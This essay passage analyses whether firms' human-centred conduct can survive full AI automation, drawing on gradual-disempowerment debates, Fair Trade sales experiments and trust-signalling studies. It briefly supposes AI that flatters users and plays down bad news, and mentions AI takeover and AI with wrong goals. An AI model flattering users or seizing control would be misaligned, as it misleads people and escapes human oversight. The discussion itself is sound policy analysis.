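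Millidge expects the owners of today's capital to meet the same difficulties as the aristocrats, whose wealth was in land while the best returns came from new kinds of capital. Buying a share of every industry would have solved this, but much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily find or buy into. A founder could borrow a little, buy one factory and use its profits to buy the next. Landowners could not capture these gains through rent either, because the manufacturer knew what a factory on a given site would earn and the landowner did not.

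Davidson answers that AI advisers could pick out promising firms, as venture capitalists do now. A commenter replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that legal access is also an obstacle, since most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example that an American retirement account could not invest directly in xAI, while the sultan of Oman could. As another commenter noted, such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they favor the people who already have access and give machines no advantage.

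Even small losses in the owners' share of the economy compound. Millidge imagines the economy renewing itself in rounds, with newcomers capturing some of the value each time. Faster growth shortens the rounds. If the original owners capture 99% of the value in each round, their share after *n* rounds is 0.99^*n*, which falls to half after 69 rounds. If they capture 50%, which Millidge thinks is probably more than incumbents manage today, their share falls to an eighth after three.

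This calculation assumes nothing flows back. Suppose that each round, 1% of the original owners' share leaks to newcomers and a tax returns 4% of the newcomers' share to the original owners. The original owners' share then settles at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 80%. The leak therefore matters less than it first appears, provided that a government is willing and able to collect the tax.

Many of the newcomers in Millidge's essay are autonomous AI agents that build up their own capital. If every AI obeys an owner, the newcomers are human founders and the companies with the best systems, and capital moves from some people to others. Millidge therefore recommends keeping AI under strict human instruction, and sees little direct economic incentive to build independent agents.

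His point about managers applies even if the AI is obedient. A shareholder with a tiny stake in each of a thousand companies has little reason to study any one of them, and would struggle to understand its inner workings. A firm run largely by AI would act faster and be even harder to follow. Its owners could collect dividends for decades while the managers decided how it treated people. They could spend those dividends at Alder, so the customers' part of the premium would survive. But they would have little power to make their own companies behave like Alder.

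Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared such owners to the British monarch in a comment on Davidson's post. Officials still collect customs revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over how they spend it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through force and the fear of it, rather than quiet drift. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to Louis XVI. The objection weakens the comparison, but Millidge's argument about managers doesn't depend on the comparison, because shareholders can lose control through inattention alone.

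Property also lasts only as long as the state enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since property already depends on the state. The reply was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson's notes contain a partial remedy, in which the government taxes AI, gives everyone a sum of money, requires them to invest it and lets them draw only the returns. Their income would then continue without a new political decision each year. This would help if the government lost interest in its citizens, but much less if it wanted their money, because it could empty the accounts it had set up.

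### What voters could do

Voters might protect the premium without owning anything. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new type of company that AI systems would run for identifiable human owners, and considers the worry that such companies would dominate the economy. Voters could tax these companies and pay the proceeds to displaced workers or to everyone. They could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or require licenses that tie a company's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness.

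Such a license would help Alder much more than a warehouse permit would, because a limit on size would stop Brook from expanding at all until its conduct improved. If regulators counted retraining and fair appeals as part of a company's record, the state could close the gap between the two firms even if customers and workers had no leverage left.

The proposal assumes that people will keep the power to vote and regulate. Millidge gives this some support. He expects political power to outlast economic power and points to the growth of welfare states. Davidson is less confident about ordinary citizens. He accepts what Kulveit and colleagues say about governments' weakening incentives, and thinks these could lead to rule by a few owners, executives and officials. He disputes only that the people at the top would lose their power too.

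Kulveit argued in reply to Davidson that if a government's AI obeys the institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it obeys a particular person, such as the president, the country has moved from a republic toward a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson wondered why officials in the first case would not see the danger and change the AI's goals. They might well do so, but that would protect their own power, and voters would benefit only if they could still remove those officials.

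Voters also elect only their own government, and it can tax or license only the companies within its reach. Many people live in countries without a leading AI company. *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that poorer countries catch up mainly by importing capital and know-how that make their workers more productive, and that full automation would remove this route. It concludes that, unless the rich become unprecedentedly generous, little except a global and highly progressive tax on capital would keep inequality from becoming extreme. No country's voters can enact such a tax alone.

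### Cheaper boycotts and better-informed buyers

Customers who dislike a firm's conduct rarely act together, because most of them don't think it's worth the effort to find each other, agree on terms and check the result. The economist Ronald Coase observed that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbors could settle many disputes privately. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could make it easy by giving each person an advocate that negotiates according to their preferences. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

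In one of Krier's examples, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the advocates of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a price for their consent. Holdouts could spoil such a deal by demanding absurd sums. Krier suggests that each member privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same payment if the deal goes through, so members who exaggerate risk losing the deal without raising their own payment. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, similarly expects AI representatives to mobilize people, negotiate and verify agreements cheaply.

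The same tools could help people decide where to shop. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models markets in which AI agents make it easier for buyers to question sellers closely and learn from earlier customers' experiences. A customer who cared about Alder's appeals desk could then learn from the experience of everyone who had used it.

AI representatives could restore much of the lost premium by improving detection, but only while people still provide enough of a firm's revenue. When people provided only 20% of Brook's revenue in the earlier example, a 30% chance of exposure did not stop Brook from outgrowing a decent firm. If AI representatives doubled that chance to 60%, Brook's expected loss would be 12%, more than the 10% that the decent firm gives up, and the decent firm would grow faster again. But if people provided less than 10% of Brook's revenue, even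 certain exposure would cost Brook less than treating people well would.

The residents in Krier's example also depend on the factory needing their consent. If the law allows the factory to pollute freely, it can ignore their price, however quickly they agreed on it. Krier acknowledges a related problem: people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.

Obedient representatives will also look for whatever their users request. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that better-informed agents with lower search costs can intensify competition between sellers. If most users ask for the lowest price, Alder will have less profit to spend on retraining, and easier shopping could make its position worse.

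### How sellers adapt

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated how sellers respond to AI assistants. Language models played 200 car renters and six rental companies, and half of the renters received an assistant. Each contract contained a fuel charge that only the driver could avoid, by refilling the tank, and an optional extra that an assistant could cancel online. When the companies could not change their terms, assistants with permission to act saved users $13.70 per renter-day. When the companies could change them, they cut fees but raised daily rates, and users kept $8.70 of the saving.

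The researchers also built a simpler market model, which predicted that people without assistants would pay $3.60 more a day as companies made up for lost fees. In the full simulation, their costs rose by only $0.38 (±$0.94). When a company drops a fee, it disappears for everyone, including customers who would never have noticed it.

Being informed helped the simulated renters less than having an assistant that could act for them. They read contract terms on 82.5% of days but canceled the extra in time on only 36% of rentals. With the assistant, they did so on 97%. Boycotts may have a similar weakness, since many people approve of them without changing where they shop. An AI that carried out its user's intentions could help. However, Huang and Xiao's renters read contracts hundreds of times as often as real shoppers do, so the simulation probably understates how much people would gain from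 information. Companies could also block the assistants easily. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters canceled in time on only 13% of rentals.

One result is less encouraging for Alder. Companies could earn a verified badge by listing both charges openly and not obstructing cancellation. The badge was worth about $6.50 to a renter but only about $2 to an assistant, perhaps because an assistant that can find and cancel a charge has less need for an honest seller. Alder's appeals desk could likewise lose some of its value as a signal if customers let AI choose their suppliers. The simulation did not test concern for other people, because its renters had only their own errands and costs to consider.

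### When firms have representatives too

Kulveit's main objection to relying on AI representatives is that firms and governments will have them too. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) starts from an illustrative division in which people hold 60% of the world's agency, meaning its capacity to pursue goals, and corporations and states hold 20% each. Suppose AI doubles what each person can do but quadruples what corporations and states can do, because they can afford far more computing power. People's share then falls from 60% to 120/280, or about 43%, even though every individual has become more capable.

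Large companies can already hire better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit argues that AI makes the imbalance worse, because companies today still rely on human thinking, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap personal AI might have no chance of outwitting a corporate system with much more computing power. A company's AI systems can also share information and work toward one goal, while its customers' AIs serve people who want different things.

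Kulveit presents this as a bet. Nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining, and his group had to cut nearly all its experiments on the subject for lack of funding. A boycott may also require less of customers than a lawsuit, because they don't have to defeat Brook's AI in an argument if they can notice misconduct and buy elsewhere. They would be at a greater disadvantage if Brook used its AI to hide misconduct or to write unfair terms that looked reasonable.

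Kulveit still wants people to have AI representatives, because he thinks it would be worse if only firms and states had them. He concludes that people also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens. Relying on AI representatives would then also mean relying on votes, because voters would have to keep such a state in place.

Representatives could also divide the public if only some people had good ones. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that wide access could strengthen grassroots groups, while unequal access would let early advantages compound. It also matters who supplies the representatives, since an assistant supplied by a retailer seems unlikely to organize a boycott of that retailer. *The Coasean Singularity?* expects firms to design and profit from AI agents, with results that depend on whether an agent works within one platform or across several.

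Davidson raised a version of this problem while trying to make the best case against his own view. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users and plays down bad news, because customers prefer it. People who wanted the truth could use honest AI to invest as well as anyone else, but the majority could still outvote them. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts the problem would become very serious, because AI has to be truthful where users can check it and AI companies' own employees would want honest advice.

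The two also disagree about where people's preferences come from. Davidson argues that people with money will shape culture by choosing what to watch and read. Kulveit replies that culture shapes those choices, and that social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence some of the richest people. If he is right, customers could keep their money and their AI representatives but gradually stop caring how Alder treats its workers.

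### Whether people would respond in time

Davidson thinks people can deal with many of these problems as they appear. A violent takeover, by AI or by people using it, might become obvious only when it was too late to stop, but a gradual loss of influence would leave time to study what was happening and use advanced AI to find remedies. People would also have more incentive to act as their situation worsened. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on this risk until later.

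He also guesses that, if people solve the technical problem of making AI do what they want, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI to warn them and help them cooperate. Critics in the comments replied that leaders often listen to bad advisers, and that some might accept a century of wealth and power even if their AI took over afterwards.

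This ranking gives little reason to expect the premium to survive. Extreme concentration of power, one of the outcomes Davidson considers much more likely, could leave ordinary customers, workers and voters with nothing to offer or withhold.

Petr Jedlička gives a different reason to expect a response. In *Why do we need social singularity?* he argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, don't adequately specify the social processes that would disempower a society without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest and political mobilization. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions have more recently gone on strike over the use of AI in creative industries. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize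 than earlier workers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because their labor protections differ. Protections are stronger in the European Union than in the United States, for example.

People might even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point when reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. He does not claim to predict when this would happen or who would win, and he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power. His historical cases leave the same uncertainty, since the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

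Davidson's advice to wait is risky if strikes and boycotts lose force as automation advances. People may also feel little urgency if their living standards are rising while their share of influence falls. Davidson accepted in the comments that AI advisers seem more likely to give too little warning of a disappointing future than of one in which everyone dies. To respond in time, people might therefore have to act while they are still comfortable and have not yet lost much.

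### What has to hold

Broad ownership would keep ordinary people in the market as customers, even if they had no say in the companies they owned. If ownership became narrow, good conduct could still be profitable, but only if the remaining owners valued it. Real shareholder control matters for the investors' part of the premium and for the public's ability to stop companies it owns from behaving like Brook.

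People's AI representatives need to be as capable as firms' systems only when the two sides work against each other, such as when a company hides its conduct or bargains over terms. For simpler tasks, such as comparing published records, a weaker system may be enough. Either kind helps only people who have money, votes or legal rights.

If votes still bind the government, they could help secure the other three conditions. Voters could spread ownership through taxes, strengthen shareholders' rights, give everyone access to a capable AI and ban tricks such as phone-only cancellation. The other three could not replace votes as easily, because property, shareholders' rights and access to AI all depend on laws that a government could change.

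## The view that human-centered conduct can last without human leverage

Alder might still keep its promises even if those safeguards fail and ordinary people own little, officials no longer answer to them, and no firm needs their money or work. Other owners could prefer to deal with a firm that treats powerless people well, and so pay the premium in place of customers and workers. People with influence over Alder could care about those it displaced. Or the promises could come to cost so little that Alder could keep them without any reward and hardly fall behind its competitors.

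### Decency as a signal between owners

Owners would still need one another. Alder might share a power plant with one firm and give another access to its routing data. Contracts can't cover everything that could go wrong in such deals, so each firm wants partners who will behave well even when they could gain by cheating. A firm willing to cheat won't admit it, but the way it treats people who can't retaliate may reveal it.

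*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) presents a game-theoretic model of this inference. The model is meant to explain why people make sacrifices to punish selfishness that did not affect them, and it includes helping a stranger as an alternative. In the model, trustworthy partners do best by cooperating when someone trusts them, while exploitative partners do best by cheating. Nobody can see which kind a partner is. The sacrifice needed to punish or help varies, and it is small more often for trustworthy partners. Because people punish or help only when the sacrifice is small, those who do so are more likely to be trustworthy.

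For example, suppose 100 firms want to share a power plant, half of them trustworthy and half exploitative. The plant's owner gains 1 from each trustworthy partner and loses 2 to each exploitative one. Treating displaced workers well is cheap for 40% of the trustworthy firms and 10% of the exploitative ones, and only those firms do it.

| Firms the plant's owner accepts | Trustworthy | Exploitative | Net gain |
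|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
| Those that treat displaced workers well | 20 | 5 | 20 − 10 = +10 |
| Those that do not | 30 | 45 | 30 − 90 = −60 |

The plant's owner does best by accepting only the firms that treat displaced workers well, even if it cares nothing for the workers. More generally, let *b* be the share of trustworthy firms times the gain from each, and *c* the share of exploitative firms times the loss from each. Good treatment can serve as the test if

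> (chance it is cheap for a trustworthy firm) / (chance it is cheap for an exploitative firm) > *c*/*b*

and if firms that fail the test are a bad bet, which requires the chance that it is expensive for an exploitative firm, divided by the same chance for a trustworthy one, to exceed *b*/*c*. Here *c*/*b* is 2. The first ratio is 4 and the second is 1.5, so both conditions hold.

Jordan and colleagues suggest why the costs might differ. Whatever makes honesty profitable for someone, such as an institution that rewards cooperation, tends to make protecting others profitable too. One benefit they list is that a victim may later help whoever stood up for them. People without leverage have little help to offer, so this part of the explanation would weaken in the world Alder faces.

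### What the experiments found

Jordan and colleagues tested the model with participants recruited online. In the first stage, a player called the signaler could share money with a stranger, pay to punish someone who had refused to share, or do both, depending on the version of the game. A second player saw what the signaler did and decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled that sum, and the signaler chose how much to return. About 400 pairs played each version. The figures below are differences, in percentage points, between signalers who shared or punished and those who did not.

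| Signal | Opportunities available | Extra money entrusted | Extra money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | Punishing only | 16 | 8 |
| Punishing | Punishing and helping | 4 | No significant difference |
| Helping | Helping only | 39 | 25 |
| Helping | Punishing and helping | 37 | 22 |

The strangers made no decisions in the game and could not reward anyone, yet signalers who helped them earned much more trust from another player. That trust was justified, since helpers returned more. Punishment lost most of its value once people could help instead, and the share of signalers who punished fell from 41% to 30%.

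Alder's retraining program resembles help, whereas refusing to trade with Brook would be closer to punishment. People also favored helpers in other experiments. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game* reports that observers preferred helpful partners more strongly than they preferred punitive ones. In *Why we don’t always punish*, 82% of choices favored third parties who had compensated a victim.

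If Brook keeps its promises to workers only while the reward exceeds the cost, its partner firms may worry that it will treat them the same way. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, studied whether people gain trust by cooperating without weighing the cost. In one experiment, participants chose whether to look up the exact cost before deciding, and in another the researchers timed how long they took to decide. Participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so were more trusted, and more trustworthy, than those who cooperated after calculating.

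The evidence on uncalculating cooperation is less secure. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tried to replicate one result from each of 26 papers. The result they chose from the paper on uncalculating cooperation did not replicate, even though they had 1,826 participants and the original study had 735. They caution that such a failure does not necessarily extend to a paper's other results. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports five further experiments in which uncalculated help signaled trustworthiness and uncalculated punishment did not. It seems safer to rely on the simpler finding that people trust those who help strangers.

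Trust of this kind may also weaken when people know they can earn it. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had participants divide money before a trust game. Some knew from the start that their choice might matter later, and others did not. Generosity was more persuasive when the giver had not known this and when observers could be sure that the generosity had happened. If good treatment of the powerless became a recognized way to win contracts, firms like Brook would copy it and partners would discount it. Alder's record from before the practice won contracts would then be more convincing than any new promise.

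### Whether owners would need this signal

The participants in these experiments had roughly equal standing, and anyone deciding whom to trust could imagine being the stranger who received nothing. The owner of a power plant, by contrast, has little reason to fear being treated like a displaced warehouse worker. Eighteenth-century slave traders relied on one another's credit, and they honored debts to fellow merchants despite how they treated the people they sold.

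Theory supports this doubt. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models people who win trust by making a sacrifice, because this suggests that they will also make the sacrifice needed to repay a favor. The conditions for this to work do not depend on whether the public benefits, so a display that helps nobody, such as some shows of loyalty, can win trust just as well. Owners could therefore show that they are reliable by spending on each other, or by wasting money in some agreed way. *Cooperating to show that you care* models a case in which the recipient of help decides whether to trust the helper. In that case, an owner seeking a partner's trust should help the partner.

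Firms run by obedient AI may also find it easy to treat different groups differently. A person who cheats the weak may start cheating friends too, because habits carry over. But a firm could instruct its AI to honor every agreement with other owners and spend nothing on anyone else, and the AI would reliably do both. How the firm treats the weak would then reveal much less about how it treats its equals.

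As with Alder's appeals desk, direct inspection could make the signal unnecessary. Suppose the plant's owner can examine each firm's AI and its standing instructions, and that 80% of trustworthy firms and 10% of exploitative firms pass. Suppose also that, among firms of the same type, passing is unrelated to how they treat displaced workers. Of the firms that pass but treat workers badly, an average of 24 are trustworthy and 4.5 exploitative, so accepting them yields 24 − 9 = 15. Of the firms that fail but treat workers well, 4 are trustworthy and 4.5 exploitative, so accepting them yields 4 − 9 = −5. The owner should therefore accept every firm that passes and reject every firm that fails, regardless of how they treated workers. Good treatment would lose its value as a signal here, much as punishment did when Jordan and colleagues let people help.

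However, a partner who has read an AI's instructions must still guess what its owner will want next year, because an obedient AI will follow whatever new instructions it gets. Owners could reduce this uncertainty with commitments they cannot reverse, such as a deposit that a third party seizes if they break a deal. Agreements lasting decades will still run into events that nobody planned for, and an owner's character would matter then. Some of the premium could therefore survive, but probably much less than the experiments would suggest.

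### How far cooperation favors good values

Trust is one reason to hope that good values will do well in competition. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this hope over the very long term. He assumes that biological humans will not be competitive workers, but separates the work from the values that direct it. A weak parent can still protect their children by hiring a strong security guard. AI could likewise do all the work in service of human values, so the important question is whether holding those values is itself a competitive disadvantage.

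In an arms race, both sides might prefer smaller arsenals and could agree to limit them if each could trust the other to comply. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. A binding agreement could also let several owners keep human review of AI decisions when they would all like to but fear falling behind one another.

The other problem arises when a competitor wants growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such competitors "locusts", though he regretted the label later in the talk. His example is an agent that burns through a galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else would prefer to end this race, but a locust has no other use for it.

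Brook is a commercial version of the locust. It might sign some agreements, such as one to end a price war that was slowing its growth. But it would not give up growth to allow human review unless other owners could penalize it for refusing, by shutting it out of power plants, markets or shared data. Cooperation among decent owners therefore restrains Brook only while they control something it needs.

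An audience member suggested that AI might follow the pattern of markets, where competition rewards firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets weight demand by buyers' resources. He allows that love and cooperation might partly survive because they are useful, but adds, "People aren't nice to the weak." The success of liberal societies does not reassure him much, because it covers only about a century and a small part of the possible political systems. During that century, states and employers also needed educated people.

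Competition might even change what decent owners value. Carlsmith notes that it may favor agents who begin to value power or growth for itself. An owner could start out seeking profit to fund good works and end up seeking only profit. His main remedy is to prevent agents that value only growth from arising or becoming too powerful. He warns that the control this requires could become tyrannical or halt learning and experiment. The remedy would also need an authority stronger than the owners it restrains.

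### AI systems as buyers

AI systems would do much of the buying in an automated economy, and they might reward good conduct even if no human customers remained. An obedient AI buyer mostly follows its owner's wishes, so the owner is really the one paying for that conduct. But instructions leave gaps. A hospital might ask its AI for reliable deliveries at a reasonable price and say nothing about displaced workers. Whether Alder's conduct counts then depends on the AI's default behavior, which its developer shaped in training. A developer could therefore create part of the premium, and its clients would pay it.

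Experiments show that AI buyers have tendencies of this sort, although they provide little evidence about ethics. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a simulated online store and varied features such as price, ratings, page position and labels. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to favor those the platform endorsed. Models differed sharply in how they weighed price and reviews. An endorsement for fair treatment of workers might attract such buyers too, but its effect could vanish when a client switched models. Sellers also gained sales by rewording their product descriptions, which suggests that claiming to be ethical might increase sales as much as being ethical.

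In Huang and Xiao's rental simulation, AI assistants placed little value on a verified badge that promised fair treatment of the buyer. An assistant told to save its user money would have even less reason to pay for fair treatment of a stranger. AI buyers could therefore sustain the premium for fair treatment if their owners or developers wanted them to, but obedience alone gives them no reason to.

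### Care from people who had leverage

People who care about the powerless want them treated well for its own sake, whether or not decency signals anything. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how much some people will give up for this. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, and the navy then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that the effort cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

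This was a large expense, but its effect on growth may have been small. If Britain had instead invested the whole 1.8% at a return of 5%, its income would have grown about 0.09 percentage points a year faster, a cumulative difference of about 5% after 60 years. If it would otherwise have spent the money on consumption, it lost even less growth. Alder's position is harder because it gives money away while its rival, Brook, reinvests everything in expansion.

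The enslaved people had no votes in Britain and no money to spend there. They had some leverage, because revolts in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica made slavery more expensive and dangerous to maintain, but the naval campaign depended on people in Britain. Kaufmann and Pape attribute its persistence partly to the abolitionists' position in Parliament. The main parties were closely matched, so a committed religious minority could exchange its support for action against the slave trade. Without those votes, equally committed abolitionists could have achieved far less.

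Hens are a clearer example because they cannot revolt. California voters approved a measure in 2008 that gave egg-laying hens more space, and a later law applied the standard to eggs from other states. Both took effect in 2015. In *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices, Consumer Welfare, and Production in California*, Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated that the laws raised egg prices by about 33% at first and by about 9% in the last six months of the study period, which ended in September 2016. Shoppers paid most visibly, and the laws kept producers from winning their business with eggs from more crowded hens. A similar law would solve Alder's problem with Brook because both firms would bear the same cost.

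In both cases, the beneficiaries had little or no leverage, while the people who cared about them had votes, money or a pivotal position in Parliament. The cases therefore show that people with power can protect those without it, but not that the protection can last after the protectors lose power too. If automation took away the leverage of most voters and shoppers, the public might care about displaced workers as much as ever but be unable to help them. The workers would then depend on the remaining owners, and under Mohseni's selection result, owners who gave less could outgrow those who gave more.

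A few generous owners might be enough if people's needs were small compared with total output. Suppose caring owners control 5% of output and supporting everyone else takes 1%. They would have to give up a fifth of their income. Economic growth could lower that fraction. If output grew tenfold while these owners kept their 5% share and the cost of support stayed the same, they would have to give up only a fiftieth.

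### When good conduct costs almost nothing

A thought experiment about settling space applies this idea to an extreme case. One civilization wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and another wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can expand just as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives in each region until the frontier has moved on. Waiting lets it use resources for ships that it would otherwise use for happiness, and its extra burden in the meantime is little more than carrying instructions for what to do later.

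Those instructions might add almost nothing to a probe's load. A self-copying probe would already need vast stores of data on navigation and manufacturing, as well as fuel, engines and shielding. If the extra instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall 0.01 light-years behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years. Chance events along the way would matter far more than this delay. Digital copies can also correct errors, so the probes would be much less likely than living things to lose their original purpose through mutation.

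The argument works only if the happier civilization is patient enough to save its resources while it still competes, and can defend what it has settled without using most of them. The argument also applies only to goals that can wait, unlike Alder's promises to its workers and customers.

Another argument is that as a group loses leverage, it becomes easier to harm, but harming it also becomes less useful. The argument comes from a debate about AI systems with their own goals, but it also applies to owners. Modern governments rarely worry about hunter-gatherers, who seldom stand in their way. Owners who fear strikes and elections have a reason to watch and suppress the public, and they lose that reason once the public cannot affect them.

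People might also keep some protections that wild animals lack. They can negotiate and follow agreements, and might use technology to keep up with machines. Powerful agents could also support a norm against harming weaker ones because they expect others to overtake them someday, much as young people have a stake in how society treats the old. That support depends on the powerful agents believing that they could fall behind and that the norm would still protect them, so a firm with a secure lead would have little need for the norm's protection.

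The comparison with hunter-gatherers also gives cause for concern, because farmers and settlers took much of their land without needing to hate or fear them. The same could happen to people whose homes stand on land that an automated economy could use for power plants. Indifference is also a weak basis for human-centered conduct, since an owner with no reason to harm displaced workers may still have no reason to retrain them or to have a human hear their complaints.

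### How small costs compound

Even a tiny growth disadvantage can become decisive if it lasts long enough. With a constant gap of 1.5 percentage points a year, Alder falls to 90% of Brook's size in seven years. With a gap of 0.01 points, the same decline takes about a thousand years. The space argument avoids this result because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, so the race ends before the difference matters. In an endless universe, the slower civilization would eventually lose almost everything still to be claimed.

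Alder could also avoid the result if the gap kept shrinking. Suppose nobody rewards Alder any longer, and its promises initially reduce its annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. If keeping them costs the same amount of money each year while Alder grows, that cost becomes a smaller share of what Alder could invest. The table compares a constant gap with one that shrinks continuously at 10% a year.

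| Years | Alder's size relative to Brook, constant gap | Alder's size relative to Brook, shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 91% |
| 50 | 47% | 86% |
| 100 | 22% | 86% |

With the shrinking gap, Alder's total loss approaches 0.015/0.10, or 0.15, so its relative size levels off at *e*^(−0.15), about 86%. Whether unrewarded good conduct survives therefore depends less on its initial cost than on whether that cost keeps falling relative to the firm's size.

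Alder's two promises might not be equally easy to keep. Retraining could become a negligible expense, since the number of human workers left to displace is limited and Alder promised each of them only a year's pay. But the cost of the appeals desk grows with the business. If Alder closes twice as many accounts, it may need twice as many human reviewers, and each hour of waiting costs more as the rest of the firm speeds up. The cost of giving people a fixed share of profits would also rise with growth, as would the cost of leaving them land that other firms wanted.

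Even a permanent gap might be tolerable if a smaller owner could keep what it had. In space, a slower civilization could hold its territory if defenders had the advantage. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that they would, but he is not convinced. On Earth, Alder could be a fifth of Brook's size and still run its appeals desk if its property were secure and it could afford energy and computing power. A growth maximizer would keep bidding for those inputs, and would have no reason to respect Alder's property if taking it became cheaper than buying it.

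## How much customers, workers and investors pay for good conduct today

Whether the legitimacy premium will last matters only if it is now large enough that losing it would make a difference. Alder's premium of 2 percentage points of growth a year was an invented figure. Researchers have measured what shoppers pay for ethically made goods and how much less pay workers will accept from an employer they approve of. Few of these studies concern anything like retraining displaced workers. Their results are also percentages of a price, a wage or a sales figure, which are not directly comparable with a loss of growth.

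### From a price or a wage to a growth rate

Suppose Alder has $100 million of capital and reinvests all its profit, so each extra $1 million of yearly profit raises its growth by one percentage point. If its wage bill is $30 million, workers who accept 2% less pay save it $600,000 a year, which adds 0.6 points. If customers buy $60 million of its services and pay 1.5% more than they would pay Brook, Alder gains $900,000, which adds 0.9 points. Workers and customers contributed the same amounts in the original example. A 5% wage discount would add 1.5 points, enough to cover Alder's whole values tax even if customers paid nothing extra.

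A firm gains much more when people who admire it pay a higher price than when they only choose it over rivals that charge the same. If Alder sells 10% more at the same price, its revenue rises by $6 million, but it also has to cover the cost of serving those customers. If $10 of every extra $100 is profit, it gains $600,000. A 10% higher price on the original sales would add $6 million to profit, ten times as much.

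### What shoppers say and what they do

*The Role Of The Beneficiary In Willingness To Pay* (Tully and Winer, 2014) pooled 83 research papers, by NYU Stern's count. On average, 60% of respondents said they would pay extra for a socially responsible product, and the mean premium was 16.8%. They would pay more when a product benefited people, for instance through better labor practices, than when it benefited the environment. This is encouraging for Alder, whose promises all concern people.

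Survey respondents may exaggerate how much they would pay for good conduct, because they want to appear decent. In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than three quarters said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits forced and child labor. A few years later, Fair Trade coffee still had only about 3% of the American retail coffee market. Some shops didn't stock it, which may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

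In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira observed how shoppers spent their own money. They ran two experiments in 26 New England stores of a large grocery chain in 2008 and 2009, using the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees that the stores sold from self-service bins. In the first experiment, each store displayed a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks and a placebo label for another four, in random order. The placebo label was the same size and color but showed only the supplier's brand name, which was already on the bin. The researchers removed other mentions of Fair Trade from the bins and sent monitors to check the displays.

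Sales of the two coffees rose by about 10% when they carried the Fair Trade label, or by about 8% in a simpler analysis. Some of these sales replaced sales of other coffees. Sales of an uncertified dark roast, the closest substitute for one of the labeled coffees, fell by about 9%. Total sales from the bins rose by only 1.6%, which could easily have been chance. A supplier may therefore gain from good conduct even if the shop that stocks its products gains little.

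In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound and displayed a sign explaining that the higher price supported Fair Trade.

| Coffee | Usual price per pound | Raised price | Change in amount sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Roast | $11.99 | $12.99 | +2% |
| Cheaper blend | $10.99 | $11.99 | More than −30% |

Buyers of the French Roast seemed willing to pay the extra 8%, though the estimated change in sales was imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. Past evidence suggests that a similar price rise without the sign would have cut sales by about a third, but that evidence comes from temporary discounts rather than price increases. Buyers of the cheaper blend reacted much as they would have without the sign, and revenue from that coffee fell by roughly a quarter. Many of them seem to have switched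 to the only other coffee still selling at $10.99.

Clothes shoppers showed a similar split. Hainmueller and Hiscox worked with Gap Inc. to test labels describing fair labor standards in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. The labels raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% but had no discernible effect on sales of cheaper items. These results are evidence that one segment of the market will pay a premium, but not that everyone who buys from Alder would pay the survey average of 16.8%.

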